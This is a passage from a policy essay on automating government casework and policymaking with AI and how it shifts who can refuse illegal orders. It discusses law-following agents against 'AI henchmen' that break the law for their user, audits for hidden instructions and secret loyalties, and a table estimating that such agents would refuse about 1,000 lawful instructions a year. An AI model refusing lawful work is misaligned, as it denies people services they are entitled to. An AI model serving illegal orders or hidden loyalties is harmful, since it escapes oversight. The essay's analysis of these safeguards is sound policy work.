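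Elected leaders also have a right to expect officials to carry out lawful policies. If voters choose a party that promised to raise a benefit, caseworkers who dislike the policy shouldn't be able to delay it for a year. Schneier and Sanders concede that AI could help new leaders act more quickly on what their voters want. O'Keefe and colleagues also see significant benefits in letting a president carry out his policies.

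The argument for refusal is therefore strongest for illegal orders and much weaker for unpopular ones, but it can be hard to tell them apart at the time. Robodebt seemed lawful to many of the people who ran it, and an ombudsman agreed with them. If officials may refuse only what a court has already ruled illegal, they will usually be too late. But a government could struggle to do anything controversial if each official may refuse whatever she thinks is illegal.

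Courts can bind an agency whether people or software do its work. A Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, and a South African judge ruled against the grant's bank checks. But a ruling may come too late. Software could stop 300,000 payments overnight, while a judge might need a week to hear a request to block it, and by then many families would have missed the rent. According to the Lawfare article, it has also become harder to get American courts to block government policies before a full hearing.

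Schneier and Sanders worry that a new leader could quickly and easily redirect an automated government. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* suggests almost the opposite problem, that automation is making the bureaucracy harder to get rid of. Old government software partly supports this view. A president can dismiss an official, but a rule in a 20-year-old program keeps applying until someone finds it, understands it and is willing to change it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found outdated systems across the British public sector that made improvements harder.

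Both could be right about different changes. Changing a cut-off that the designers expected people to adjust may take a minute, while changing how the system defines a household may take years. A language model that takes its instructions in plain English should be easier to redirect than older software, so newer systems probably fit Schneier and Sanders's warning better. But an agent's setup also includes its data, its connections to other systems and the supplier's contract, which may all outlast the government that chose them.

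### Four sequences

The order in which governments adopt AI for different kinds of work affects how many people can still object and what they can object to. The table compares four possible sequences, on the assumption that AI takes over most of the work at each stage. No national government has yet let it do that.

| Sequence | Who gains control | Who can still refuse | Safeguard needed first |
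|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom first | Leaders, and whoever can change the casework system | Policy advisers, lawyers and the system's engineers | An independent veto over changes to the system |
| Top first | Leaders, or the firms that supply their advice | Caseworkers | Records of the advice, and data for parliament |
| Both together | Whoever controls the systems used for both | Very few people inside government | Outside checks, including systems that obey court orders |
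| Bottom automated on orders from the top | The leader who chooses what to automate | Few caseworkers, and managers under pressure to comply | Parliament's approval before staff leave |

If AI takes over casework first, an illegal order still has to pass through advisers and government lawyers before it reaches the software. They can object, resign or leak. But there are far fewer of them than caseworkers, they work closely with ministers, and some owe their jobs to those ministers. Once an order gets past them, only a handful of engineers may be left to stop it, so the veto needs to be in place before AI replaces the caseworkers.

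If AI enters policymaking first, the 5,000 caseworkers remain. A minister with excellent AI advice still has to persuade them, so this sequence leaves the best protection against a sudden abuse of power, but little against a gradual shift in who shapes policy. Caseworkers can recognise that an order to stop protesters' benefits is wrong, but they can't see that a briefing left out the option that would have served claimants better. Parliament has no chance of spotting that omission without the data and a record of the advice.

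Automating policy and casework together would be the most dangerous, especially if the same model wrote the policy and applied it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe AI as a possible "cognitive proxy" for the president, which would convey his preferences to every level of government. Today a president's wishes pass through many people who misunderstand them, soften them or ask whether he really means it. A proxy could remove honest misunderstandings, but it would also remove the softening and the questioning, so any serious check would have to come from outside the executive.

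When leaders order the automation of casework, the result can look like ordinary bottom-up adoption, but the leader chooses where to start. An agency left to itself will probably automate its most repetitive work first, whereas a president could begin with the office that keeps raising legal objections. Managers may also hesitate to object if their careers depend on adopting AI quickly. Under the Emirati plan for AI agents, ministers' assessments partly depend on this. Of the four sequences, this one is closest to what several governments have begun, though on a much smaller scale than assumed in the table.

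Orders like these are also hard to reverse. A new government could cancel the software in a day but would need years to hire and train 5,000 caseworkers. In the meantime it would have to use the system it had campaigned against, or leave people without payments. Keeping some experienced staff who can handle claims by hand would cost money every year, and a government looking for savings would be tempted to cut them first.

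American research found in 1982 that computing mostly strengthened whoever was already powerful, so starting conditions may matter as much as whether AI enters policy or casework first. A country with independent courts and a strong parliament might automate casework first and suffer little harm. Either order would probably strengthen a ruler who already controls the courts.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

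If human refusal is worth keeping, governments could try to build it into AI systems. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when the person giving the orders tells them to break it. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would serve their user loyally and break the law when that helped the user.

An AI agent that handles benefits would refuse to stop paying protesters, because no law allows that. In this example it would be a better check than most caseworkers, since it wouldn't fear for its job and every copy would refuse. An elected leader would keep full control over lawful policy, which answers much of the democratic objection.

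The example is easy because the order is plainly illegal. In harder cases, someone has to decide what the law means. In the US, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interprets the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether it needs reform so that biased opinions can't be used to approve harmful uses of AI. If the agent accepted that office's opinion on everything, a president could bypass the safeguard by appointing friendly lawyers. If the agent relied on its own reading of the law, the firm that trained it would gain influence over what governments may do.

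False alarms are another problem. Suppose agents receive 100,000 instructions a year, ten of which are illegal. They refuse nine of the illegal ones and 1% of the lawful ones, or about 1,000.

| | Refused | Carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal instructions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Lawful instructions | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

More than 99% of the refusals would be mistakes, as with a fraud model that looks for something rare, and officials would soon get used to overriding them. It would be better for the agent to pause and send the instruction to an independent lawyer. Reviewing 1,009 instructions at half an hour each would take about 505 hours, or roughly a third of one lawyer's working year, which is little work if it stops nine illegal orders.

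Court orders are an easier place to begin than a constitution, because an order like "Restore these 2,000 payments by Friday" needs much less interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could comply automatically with such orders and with demands for information from Congress. Somebody would still have to check that an order was genuine, because otherwise someone could use a forged one to control the whole system.

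None of this helps if leaders can replace the agent with a more obedient one. A legislature would have to require law-following systems when agencies buy AI, and inspectors would have to test the version in use and check it for hidden instructions and secret loyalties. 80,000 Hours considers such audits fairly promising but warns that people in authority might remove safeguards once they became inconvenient. Law-following AI remains a proposal, and no government has shown that it would constrain a leader determined to get round it.

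### The same tools for parliaments and courts

Another response is to help the other branches of government keep up. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI could help Congress draft laws and respond faster to abuses, and that courts may need their own tools to match the executive. They also ask whether AI could let whistleblowers pass on information without being traced. That would help the few officials left in an automated department, who would otherwise be easy to identify because so few people would know about any given order.

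Competition between AI companies may partly limit the concentration of power. 80,000 Hours points out that if many companies keep selling good models to the public, access to AI could even out differences between people. A member of parliament can already use a commercial chatbot to question a 200-page bill in a way that once needed a team of researchers. Access would become less equal if developers or governments kept the strongest models for themselves. They can have good reasons to do that, since a model that is very good at finding government wrongdoing may also be very good at hacking, but restricting it would leave more power with whoever still had access.

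Buying the same model for everyone would also give everyone the same supplier. If a ministry's model leaves out an option, a parliamentary committee using the same model to check the ministry's work may miss the option too. The committee would do better with a different model, or a publicly built one. Schneier and Sanders recommend developing AI in transparent public institutions alongside commercial AI, and give Singapore's public models as an example.

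Equal access to AI also does little good without equal access to information. Suppose 300,000 people lose their benefits overnight and a parliamentary committee wants to know why. Its AI could compare all their files in an afternoon and find that they had attended the same protest. But it would need the files, the agents' instructions from before and after the change, and the name of whoever approved it. The agency has these records, if it kept them, and giving the committee a better model won't compel the agency to hand them over.
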